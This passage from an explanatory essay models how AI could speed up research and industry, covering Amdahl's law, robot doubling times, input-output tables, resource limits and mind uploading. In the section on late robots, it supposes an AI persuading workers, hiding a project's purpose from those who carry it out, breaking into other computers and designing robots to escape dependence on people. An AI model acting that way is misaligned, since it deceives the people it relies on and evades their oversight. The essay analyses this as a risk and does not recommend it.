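Even if the 80% took no time, the gain would be only 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Making the AI ten times faster again would therefore raise the gain only from 4.8 to just under 5. Halving the time spent on physical tests would raise it from 4.8 to about 9.3.

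Similar limits can arise within software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one of two programs that a system needs. Progress is fast at first and then stalls, because the other program uses most of the computing time. A program may also be near its efficiency limit. One that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

### Can more thinking replace physical work?

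Amdahl's law assumes that the physical part of a job stays fixed. In practice, extra thinking can sometimes save physical work, as when better planning makes ten experiments do the job of a hundred. Economists describe this kind of exchange with a production function, which gives total output for each combination of inputs. A common one is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, C is cognitive work and P is physical work. The two have equal weight, and the exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes

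Y = 1 ÷ (½/C + ½/P).

When C = P = 1, output is also 1. If AI makes cognitive work a hundred times as plentiful while physical work stays at 1, output rises to 1.98. With unlimited cognitive work, the term ½/C vanishes and output is 2, only double the starting level. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a process that is half physical.

Whether this cap exists depends on the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows how output changes when physical work stays at 1.

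| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | No cap |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | No cap |

The cap disappears once the elasticity reaches 1. Slightly below 1 there is still a cap, but it may be too high to matter for a long time. So a sceptic has to show both that physical work is essential and that thinking is a poor substitute for it.

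Nobody knows the elasticity for the economy as a whole, and it surely differs between mathematics and mining. It is uncertain even for AI research, where the scarce physical input is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with 10% going to final training runs. Two of them had earlier tried to measure how well research labour can replace such experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

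### If hard physical tasks stay human

The economist Pascual Restrepo built a growth model in 2025 in which AI can do any human task, given enough computing power. The amount of each task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is finite for every task and computing power keeps growing, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same job. The economy becomes so large in comparison that labour's share of income approaches zero.

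Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive ones, and makes it infinite for some essential physical tasks. People then have to keep doing those tasks however much computing power there is. He combines the two kinds of work in a function with an elasticity of exactly 1:

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β.

Here A is general productivity and β is the weight of physical work. As AI takes over cognitive work, labour's share of income falls to β rather than to zero.

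Growth continues under this result, which concerns who receives the income. If β is 0.5, the number of workers stays fixed, and computing power grows by 20% a year, then output grows by 10% a year. Wages also rise by 10% a year, because the same number of workers still receives half of output.

The steady share depends on the elasticity Bara chose. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, the share going to physical work would rise towards 100% while output stayed below 2. At an elasticity of 2, the share would fall towards zero even though people still did all the physical work.

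It also depends on α being infinite or computing power having a limit. Bara shows this with a numerical example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and labour's share falls to half. After about 92 years AI takes over the physical task too, and the share falls to zero.

These dates aren't usable as forecasts. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but his example uses 10²² operations for a whole year, which understates capacity by a factor of about 31.5 million. Correcting this would make the physical task automatable after about six years instead of 92. The example also has only half a million full-time workers, and replacing billions would take far more computing power.

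An infinite α is hard to defend on computing grounds alone, because human brains do all these physical tasks with finite resources. People might keep doing some tasks for other reasons, such as laws, customers' preferences or the fragile hands of today's robots. Those obstacles could be temporary, and more computing power would not remove them, so a model that measures every obstacle in computing power describes them poorly. Bara's extension is most convincing as an account of a long transition in which physical workers remain valuable because machines can't yet replace them.

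### Ways round a physical bottleneck

Developers can rearrange their work so that less of it depends on the slow step. Davidson and colleagues expect them to start with improvements that take effect quickly, such as refining a trained model, then move to chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting. Companies could also move chips from other uses to AI research. Davidson and colleagues add that the slowest activities often contribute little to progress. Basic research on materials, for example, may take far longer than designing new chips but matters less. The slowest activity therefore may not set the pace. But the quick improvements will eventually run out, and the slow ones will then make up a larger share of what remains.

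Simulation can replace some physical experiments. In the Amdahl example, physical tests took 20% of the project's time. If simulation eliminated three-quarters of them, the rest would take 5% of the original time, and the maximum speedup would rise from 5-fold to 20-fold. However, the sim-to-real gap in robotics suggests that simulation will help much more in some fields than in others.

People can also supply the physical work for a time. They already build the data centres and run the chip factories, and AI may free many office workers for manual jobs. In the production example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling physical work would raise the cap from 2 to 4. These gains end when there are no more people to move, but they could last long enough for AI to design better robots.

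As long as the process depends on people, they can slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Anthropic delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal limits on AI systems improving AI.

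### Knowledge and the material economy

Vinge's argument requires only a singularity in knowledge, in which AI systems would make discoveries faster than people could follow. This could arrive well before a singularity in the material economy, in which machines would also transform the production of food, buildings, energy and everything else that people use.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish AI's narrow capabilities, which improve AI software, from its broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become extremely good at optimising programs without becoming much better at running a hospital. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and expect it to show up mainly in programming, mathematics, games and other areas where a computer can check the answer.

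The measurements so far fit this picture. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures of AI ability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. The wider economy had changed far less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But businesses often adopt new technology slowly, so the survey doesn't prove that AI's abilities are narrow.

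Physical limits also constrain the growth of knowledge. Biologists, for example, have to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore advance quickly in mathematics and software, which need no laboratory, while experimental sciences advanced only as fast as their slowest tests. AI might also learn more from existing experiments, which would speed up those sciences until the need for new data slowed them again.

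How long the gap between knowledge and production would last is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues describe three possibilities that they find fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** Software and chip designs can't sustain acceleration, so AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots and new chip factories speed it up.
- **Bumpy:** Software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold and then slows, leaving a wait before the physical loops take over.
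- **Rapid:** Software efficiency rises at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster.

In the rapid case, a singularity in knowledge would bring the material singularity sooner. AI's designs would still have to work in real factories, and people or robots would have to build the first of them at today's speeds.

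## How fast could machines build more machines?

An industrial explosion could begin once machine production was no longer limited by the number of available human workers. Researchers disagree about how soon very capable AI would bring this about, because they disagree about what robots lack.

### Would smarter AI be enough?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks robots mainly lack intelligent control. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says today's systems are not close to it. But he argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could also operate a robot.

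In his view, the machinery is mostly good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

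Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robotics is limited by hardware as well as intelligence. Even with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm, today's robots couldn't do everything people do. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry only 4. Electric motors also work badly at small sizes. The British research agency ARIA is funding possible solutions, including artificial muscles, magnetic replacements for gearboxes and touch-sensitive skins. AI could suggest designs for all of these, but someone would still have to make samples and test them, for example to see whether a skin survives a month of hard use.

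Part of the disagreement is about which tasks matter. Inference Magazine discusses whether robots could do all human work. Binder's argument requires them to do only the work of heavy industry, such as mining, construction and machining, because building more machines doesn't require babysitters or lawyers. Factories can also change a job to suit a robot, for instance by bolting a tool directly to its arm so it doesn't need a hand. Repairs in cramped places, which heavy industry also needs, are harder to adapt in this way.

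A reader's reply to the Inference essay suggests testing the two views with teleoperated robots. If people can learn to do a job through such a robot, its body isn't the obstacle, and an AI at least as capable as they are should be able to do the job too. Researchers could choose jobs from the whole supply chain, such as replacing a worn bearing in a mine or connecting a cable inside a cabinet, and let skilled operators practise them for weeks. Success would support Binder, while failure would support Inference Magazine only if the robot's body caused it. Operators might instead fail because of poor controls, which often don't let them feel what the robot is touching.

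The round puzzle piece that GPT-6 Astra usually failed to fit would be a good first test, since a person could try to fit it using the same arm. Engineers would also need endurance tests, because a ten-minute demonstration can't show whether a robotic hand will last for years.

The evidence favours Binder on control and Inference Magazine on durability. Physical Intelligence completed most of Holson's first set of chores with simple grippers and no force sensors, so better software had been the missing part. But better software alone won't stop a robot hand's cables from wearing out, and few makers of robot hands have shown that their products survive long use.

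### People directed by AI

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to speed up in three stages. They call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

In the first stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do, advise them and coordinate large projects. This requires no new robots, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. *The Industrial Explosion*, a summary of their work on LessWrong, says this increase could happen within a few years.

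| Source of the gain | Basis for the estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average | About 2 times |
| Better-run firms | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7–3.7 times as productive | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | Office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their work | About 2 times |

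Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round to 10. At the low end of the two measured ranges, the result is only about 5:

1.5 × 1.7 × 2 = 5.1.

Even this estimate may count some gains twice, since firms are productive partly because their workers are. Extra workers also need equipment, and a second person adds little at a machine already in use. A severalfold gain therefore seems easier to defend than a tenfold one.

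### Factories that build factories

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine many factories that make parts for one another's machines and can together reproduce the whole system, rather than a single robot that copies itself.

They estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. The first compares how much physical capital factories have with how much value they add each year. In 2022, US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value. (The note gives both figures in billions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that value were new capital, manufacturers would match their existing stock in

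5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, so they arrive at a year or less.

The second method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and they assume it is also twice as productive an hour as an average worker. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. They raise this to one or two years to include the cost of new factories, which is higher when they are built in a hurry. They then lower the estimate to about a year because AI labour would be cheap.

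Neither method gives a precise answer. The final estimate of the doubling time is about a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. Today's robots are slower than people, so they would take much longer to pay for themselves.

The third stage uses very small machines, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, while rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these animals to argue that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that such speeds are physically possible, but not that anyone could design a machine to match them. Flies also rely on food made by other organisms, and people can't direct them to manufacture other products.

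### What happens when growth speeds up

If robots never became easier to make, their number would keep doubling at the same interval. But production costs usually fall as an industry grows. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Suppose the first doubling takes T years, and the growth rate doubles after every k doublings. The first k doublings take kT years, the next k take half as long, and so on. The total is

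kT × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2kT.

The table shows where this total ends up, in years.

| First doubling | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 years | 12 | 36 | 60 |

Davidson and Hadshar think k is probably between 1 and 5, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, and they give 3 for the economy as a whole. A k of 3 agrees with Todd's assumption that robot costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, since three such cuts leave about half the original cost. At 5% per doubling, the low end of Todd's range, k would be about 13.5, and the total would be 27 years even if the first doubling took only one year.

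The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. People built those robots, and the number depended on customer demand. The total of 36 years is therefore what we would get if automation didn't speed up the first doubling, not a forecast.

As in Chalmers's speed argument, the model assumes infinitely many doublings, but physical limits would end the growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body uses. Reaching that number from 100,000 humanoids would be a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. With T = 1 and k = 3, the last three doublings would take 17 hours each.

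Materials might run out first. If each robot weighed 50 kilograms, 10¹⁴ of them would weigh 5 trillion tonnes, 57 times as much as all the iron in known ore reserves. Unless builders used other materials, growth would have to stop about six doublings earlier. There would be far fewer robots in the end, but growth would stop only about a week sooner, because the last doublings in the model happen so close together.

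A minimum construction time would make a much larger difference. If no doubling could take less than six months, the first three would still take three years, but the other 27 would take 13.5 years, so the whole process would last 16.5 years instead of six. The model clearly needs a minimum, since with k = 1 the doubling time eventually falls below a second.

### What input-output tables record

Binder's series on LessWrong, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, they record the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables record how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. Binder used 2017 figures for 398 industries.

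His calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow together at the same rate:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods and services used up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings needed. The output left after Ax and Dx goes into new capacity, and g is the fastest growth rate it can support.

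With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k, where k is now the equipment needed per dollar of output. Suppose producing each dollar of output requires 70 cents' worth of equipment, uses up 10 cents' worth of it, and consumes 50 cents of materials and energy. The remaining 40 cents can pay for new equipment, so g = 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57% a year. If growth compounds continuously, output doubles in about 1.2 years.

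Binder first treats labour as free, so growth depends only on how fast factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. Real economies grow far more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because new factories would be useless without workers. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more costs. The last column assumes that factories run around the clock, except for realistic maintenance breaks.

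| Costs included | Doubling time with today's operating hours | Doubling time with round-the-clock work |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers that replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output used for consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

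The headline figure of about a year therefore requires nearly all output to go into growth. One commenter on the series asked who would buy so much, since people don't need a new car every other day. Others answered that the factories' owners might want more factories or might be in an arms race. This is possible, but we can't tell from the tables whether anyone would choose to put so much output into growth.

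Binder assumes that robots cost $30,000 each. If robots and computing power both cost ten times his central estimates, the doubling time with today's operating hours would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. He writes in AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but in his table it cuts the growth rate by about 40%. Higher costs would only slow growth. Jobs that no robot can do at any price would be a more serious problem, and he assumes there are none.

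It also leaves out new technology, which could make growth faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories used the existing or historical methods best suited to cheap robot labour. Some of these methods date from 1947, when factories used more workers and less machinery. A post introducing Moorhouse's interview of Binder (2026) fairly describes this work as showing that an industrial explosion is possible but revealing very little about how likely it is.

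### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few of the things that would let it grow quickly. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States now. Metals' share of output would need to rise elevenfold. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the change would take if people kept consuming at least as much as they do now.

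Energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. With round-the-clock work, half-year construction delays and half of output invested, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. Annual doubling would therefore begin several years after full automation, even if every machine worked as planned.

A relatively small investment could start the process. In a simpler version of the model, putting 13% of the economy's output into automated factories each year doubles total output in about five years. Putting in only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve years, because the factories reinvest everything they make. But this works only if the first small group of factories can already reproduce itself.

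### Materials and energy

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments, including production bottlenecks and regulation, against the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster. Binder's figures help examine several of these arguments more closely.

Metals look like a modest problem at first. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the yearly growth rate by about two percentage points.

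His estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is only 3.3 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar point out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. This precedent is reassuring for the first few doublings, but earlier economies had decades to adapt.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and roughly 1.5 trillion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's physical capital would use 0.7–1 trillion barrels, while a fivefold increase would use more than remains. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

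An automated economy could run on electricity instead of fossil fuels, but it would grow more slowly. With costs projected for 2030, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years with fossil fuels to 1.4 with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours would not be enough for a reliable supply, so a solar economy would probably grow more slowly than this estimate.

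Energy also sets the tightest limit on the whole system, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each industry has a payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. An economy cannot keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry can reproduce itself, so better robots would help little if power stations still had long payback times.

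### Construction time and regulation

A half-built factory produces nothing. If equipment could grow at a rate a without delays, and every new piece takes L years to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

With Binder's rate of 79% a year for round-the-clock work, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.2 years, a two-year delay raises it to 1.9, and a ten-year delay to 4.3. This simple formula treats the whole economy as one industry, but it shows that even long delays only slow growth and don't stop it.

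Delays matter more as technology improves. If equipment became ten times as productive but still took six months to start working, growth would be only about four times as fast. Binder's estimate of four to eight months therefore depends on very quick construction. It excludes all the time spent on permits and other administration, as well as the years-long waiting lists for equipment such as transformers.

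The research organisation Forethought, introducing its interview with Binder, says his estimate of annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That may be true of rules that add a year or two, but not of a ban. Binder thinks a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed automated factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This is plausible over several decades, but in the short run a permissive country would need its own chips, ores and machine tools, or partners willing to sell them. A few countries that control essential supplies could therefore delay everyone else.

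### Every part of the supply chain

Input-output tables combine thousands of products into a few hundred industries, which can hide a shortage of one essential part. Reducers, for example, are a tiny part of the economy and the tables include them in a much larger industry, but the current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced computer chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for slow production by building more capacity. But he acknowledged he hadn't studied chips in detail. A part's small share of the cost is weak evidence that it will be easy to supply, because a factory missing one essential machine may produce nothing.

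The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a set of complementary tasks, which suggests that a few jobs that robots can't do could hold back the whole economy. Binder answers that people could do those jobs. If machines took over 19 of every 20 tasks, workers from those 19 could move to the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

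At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes 4.3 years, so engineers would have to work fast. The argument also assumes that workers can switch jobs. A former accountant following an AI's instructions could probably learn to pull cables through a building, but learning to repair the machines that print computer chips might take years of practice.

In Asterisk, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says AI that can sustain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years. She also suggests tracking weaker milestones based on how many people a given population of AI systems would need and how much expertise those people must have. A similar measure could be used for industry. If automated mines, factories and power stations needed a tenth as many people for the same output, their output could grow tenfold with the same workforce, even though they would still need people.

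## What changes if uploads or robots come late?

As long as industry needs people for even a few tasks, those people have some influence over how fast it grows. How long industry needs them, and what replaces them, depends on the order in which uploads, AI and robots arrive.

| What arrives first | Who does most of the thinking | Who does the physical work | What biological people do |
|---|---|---|---|
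| Uploads | Copies of a small number of people | People at first, then uploads controlling robot bodies | Live on investments |
| AI, with robots late | AI systems | People | Build and repair the machines |
| AI and robots, with uploads late | AI systems | Robots | Live beside machines they can't join |

Any of these outcomes could be a post-human era, but the most capable agents would start out with human memories and motives only if uploads came first.

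### If uploads came first

The economist Robin Hanson has worked on this scenario since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he assumed that designing human-level AI is harder than copying a brain. He thought, as Sandberg and Bostrom later did, that neuroscientists could copy a brain without understanding how it is organised, much as programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works.

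An upload is software, so it can copy itself. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered a loan to buy a second computer brain, where a copy of her would work to repay it. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose the loan costs the copy $10,000 a year, power and upkeep cost $5,000, and the copy could live happily enough on another $5,000. The lawyer will then keep agreeing to copies until a lawyer's yearly pay falls to $20,000. Most lawyers might refuse to work for so little, but a few willing uploads could fill the whole market with their copies.

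Uploads could also run faster than the brains they came from. Hanson calculated that, with very advanced hardware, an upload in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as a person. Speed would not protect an upload's income, though. An upload that drafts ten times as many contracts at the same price earns ten times as much, but it also has to pay for faster hardware.

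Total wealth would rise even as wages fell. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson points out that today's economy can make machines faster than it can raise and train workers, so each extra machine adds less. He also wrote IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which puts direct wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. A standard formula with that share is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

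where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, but doubling both K and L doubles it. If factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, the diminishing returns would disappear. This doesn't depend on the workers being uploads, and any AI that could do most human work would have the same effect.

Hanson expects such an economy to double every month or faster, compared with every 15 years or so now. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years. He bases the rate partly on history, since growth became 250 times faster when farming began and 60 times faster with industry. Two cases are weak evidence, and speedups of 60 and 250 times would cut a 15-year doubling time to three months and three weeks, not the month to a week he states. Binder's estimate of about a year, which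 comes from data on real industries, seems a better guide until factories improve a great deal.

This whole population might be copied from very few people. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects a few hundred originals, perhaps a thousand, to be enough. Investors would lend to the most productive candidates and to those most willing to work for low pay, so uploads with those traits would multiply. Human values could then change quickly, even though every upload began as an ordinary person.

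Hanson expects biological people to lose their jobs but live comfortably on investments in the upload economy. Those with no savings would have nothing to live on unless governments taxed uploads and shared out the money, as he suggests. Investors would also need the uploads to keep respecting their property. Hanson thinks they would, because groups that live and work together rarely fight; short people, for example, don't plot to murder tall people. But short and tall people do the same jobs at the same speed, while uploads would need their investors less and less.

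Some manual workers might keep their jobs for a while. Early uploads would have only crude hands and eyes, so Hanson thought "janitorial jobs should be safer longer than programmer jobs". Later, uploads could control robots remotely. Kling (2008) objected that a brain depends on the experiences of its own body, so an emulator plugged into Kling's body couldn't catch a baseball. A reader replied that the emulator would be a copy of a brain that had learned in that body. This answers the baseball case, but an upload in a robot with different hands would still need practice.

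### Why AI will probably come first

Hanson's scenario depends on AI arriving very slowly. In *The Age of Em*, he describes asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far the field had come in that time. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human-level ability, which at a steady pace implies 200 to 400 years in total. That pace is now plainly out of date. AI systems have proved major theorems, but researchers have not yet finished emulating a worm.

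In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median probabilities were 50% for a machine-learning system and 15% for a brain simulation. The respondents thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle (88% against 70%), but expected them to arrive later. The survey is indirect evidence because it asked about experience rather than ability. Caviola and Saad also warn that it probably overrepresented people who take the subject seriously.

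Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, thinks few people will still want to emulate a brain if AI comes first, just as few engineers want aeroplanes with flapping wings. He adds that emulation is hard to fund because it has no uses until it works. This is a good argument against emulation as a way to get machine intelligence, but it doesn't apply to people who hope to survive as uploads, because a different kind of mind would be no substitute. Uploading might therefore follow AI, and AI might do much of the research.

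### Would brain mapping produce brain-inspired AI?

An attempt to emulate a brain might produce another kind of AI on the way. An engineer could take a few of the brain's principles that the emulation project had uncovered, fill the gaps with ordinary software, and finish before anyone had copied a whole brain.

Eth (2017) writes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 emulation roadmap, considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous route to human-level AI. Such a system would be as hard to understand as a brain but would lack the compassion a copied person might have. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) similarly describes AI with human patterns of thought but no human motivations. Eth draws safety as a J-shaped curve that falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply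 as it approaches a full copy. The curve illustrates an opinion and is not based on measurements.

One reply is that emulators and AI engineers need different information about the brain. Eth writes that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding, while emulation requires more detail. A connectome is nearly all detail. It shows the connections an adult animal ended up with, but an engineer would rather know the rules by which the animal learned. Engineers also built today's AI systems without a complete connectome of any mammal, so they evidently don't need one.

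This reply works well for wiring maps but less well for the rest of an emulation project. To run a copied brain for more than a few minutes, researchers have to discover how its synapses change with experience, and that could be what an AI engineer wants to know. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to use neuroscience in AI, including training AI systems on recordings of brain activity. Most of its proposals need recordings, behavioural data or general principles rather than a complete wiring map.

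Chalmers suggests that researchers could also build an emulation by brute force first and work out how it works later by experimenting on it. But brute force has so far failed with the worm because researchers do not know enough about how its neurons behave. Partial understanding therefore looks more likely to come before full emulation than after it. It might not make much difference to AI, since machine learning is advancing quickly without it.

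### If robots come late

Suppose AI can do every remote job, but robots still can't maintain a data centre, power station or chip factory. People would have to replace failed parts, lay cables and build anything new. If they all stopped, the machines running the AI would eventually break down. So an AI system that damaged human society badly enough would also damage its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

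This dependence could give societies time. New data centres and factories are large, slow to build and easy to see, so governments could set conditions before approving them. Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. Workers might gain too, because better machines can make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares automation to a rising sea that floods one task after another. People who do the tasks not yet automated could earn more, although he expects most income to go to the owners of land and machines.

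Bargaining power is useful only if people can credibly refuse to work. Suppose a company needs 10,000 technicians and a million people could do the job. Then 99% of them could refuse and the company would still fill every post. If only 12,000 people had the skills, a refusal by one in five would leave it short. Small groups with rare skills, such as those who repair the machines that print computer chips, therefore have the strongest position. Their position is better than that of Hanson's lawyers, because an employer can't copy the one technician who agrees to work. But AI could help train more technicians, which would slowly weaken these groups' bargaining power.

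Even people with rare skills might not use their position to control AI. They could ask for higher pay instead, and a company whose AI earned billions could afford it. An AI system might persuade them that its plans were good, or direct each worker through a headset without revealing the project's overall purpose. Workers wouldn't have to be foolish to go along with this, since someone who replaces a faulty power supply may have no way to know what the computer will do next.

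Governments could act for everybody, for instance by licensing essential work, but they would have to do it together or the work would move to countries with looser rules. They might also be too slow. Hanson expects organisations run by fast machine minds to decide so quickly that human committees and regulators would matter less.

Late robots would also limit AI's growth more than they would limit what it could do with existing equipment. An AI system in a data centre maintained by people could still break into other computers, or design the robots that would end its dependence on people. The delay would help most if people used it to decide which conditions AI had to meet before they handed over the last physical jobs.

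### If uploads come late

If robots arrive while uploading is still impossible, people could live alongside superhuman machines but couldn't become like them by moving into computers. Moravec's hope that humans would be full participants would then depend on other methods, such as the close brain-computer links that Vinge lists.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways of uploading a person:

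- **Destructive:** Technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording its neurons and their connections. They load the result into a computer model, and the original is gone.
- **Gradual:** Tiny devices attach themselves to neurons. Each learns to imitate its neuron and then takes its place, until the whole brain is artificial.
- **Nondestructive:** Devices or a scanner record everything needed for the model but leave the brain intact.

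Moravec imagined a surgeon who replaces the brain one thin layer at a time, which is a form of gradual uploading. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind for the person, but nobody has devices that could do it. Today's laboratory methods cut up a dead brain, so they are much closer to destructive uploading.

If uploading comes late, some people alive now might still be uploaded. They could have their brains preserved after death and hope that later technology could read them. Chalmers also considers "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds someone from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. He thinks the result might be close to the original, since human brains have much in common and the AI would only have to work out the differences. But the AI would have to guess at anything the records left out.

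### Would the upload be conscious?

Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how a computer could produce experience, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

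His main argument imagines gradual uploading done perfectly. Each artificial part has the same effects on its neighbours as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves just as before. Consciousness could then do one of three things:

1. It vanishes suddenly. One tiny replacement, perhaps of a single neuron, would have to separate a full inner life from none at all.
2. It fades. The person might lose all experience of colour, for example, while still describing sunsets and sincerely believing that nothing had changed.
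3. It remains throughout.

Chalmers finds the third possibility by far the most plausible, and concludes that a complete upload would be conscious too. A biological theorist can accept the second, however strange it seems, and say that a person with a half-artificial brain would be mistaken about their own experience. The argument also assumes perfect replacements. A real emulation would leave out some chemistry and approximate the rest, and somebody would have to decide whether the missing parts mattered to experience as well as to behaviour.

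### Would it be the same person?

An upload could be conscious without being the same person as the original. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin of him would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as he does, but if someone killed him, he would not survive just because the twin did.

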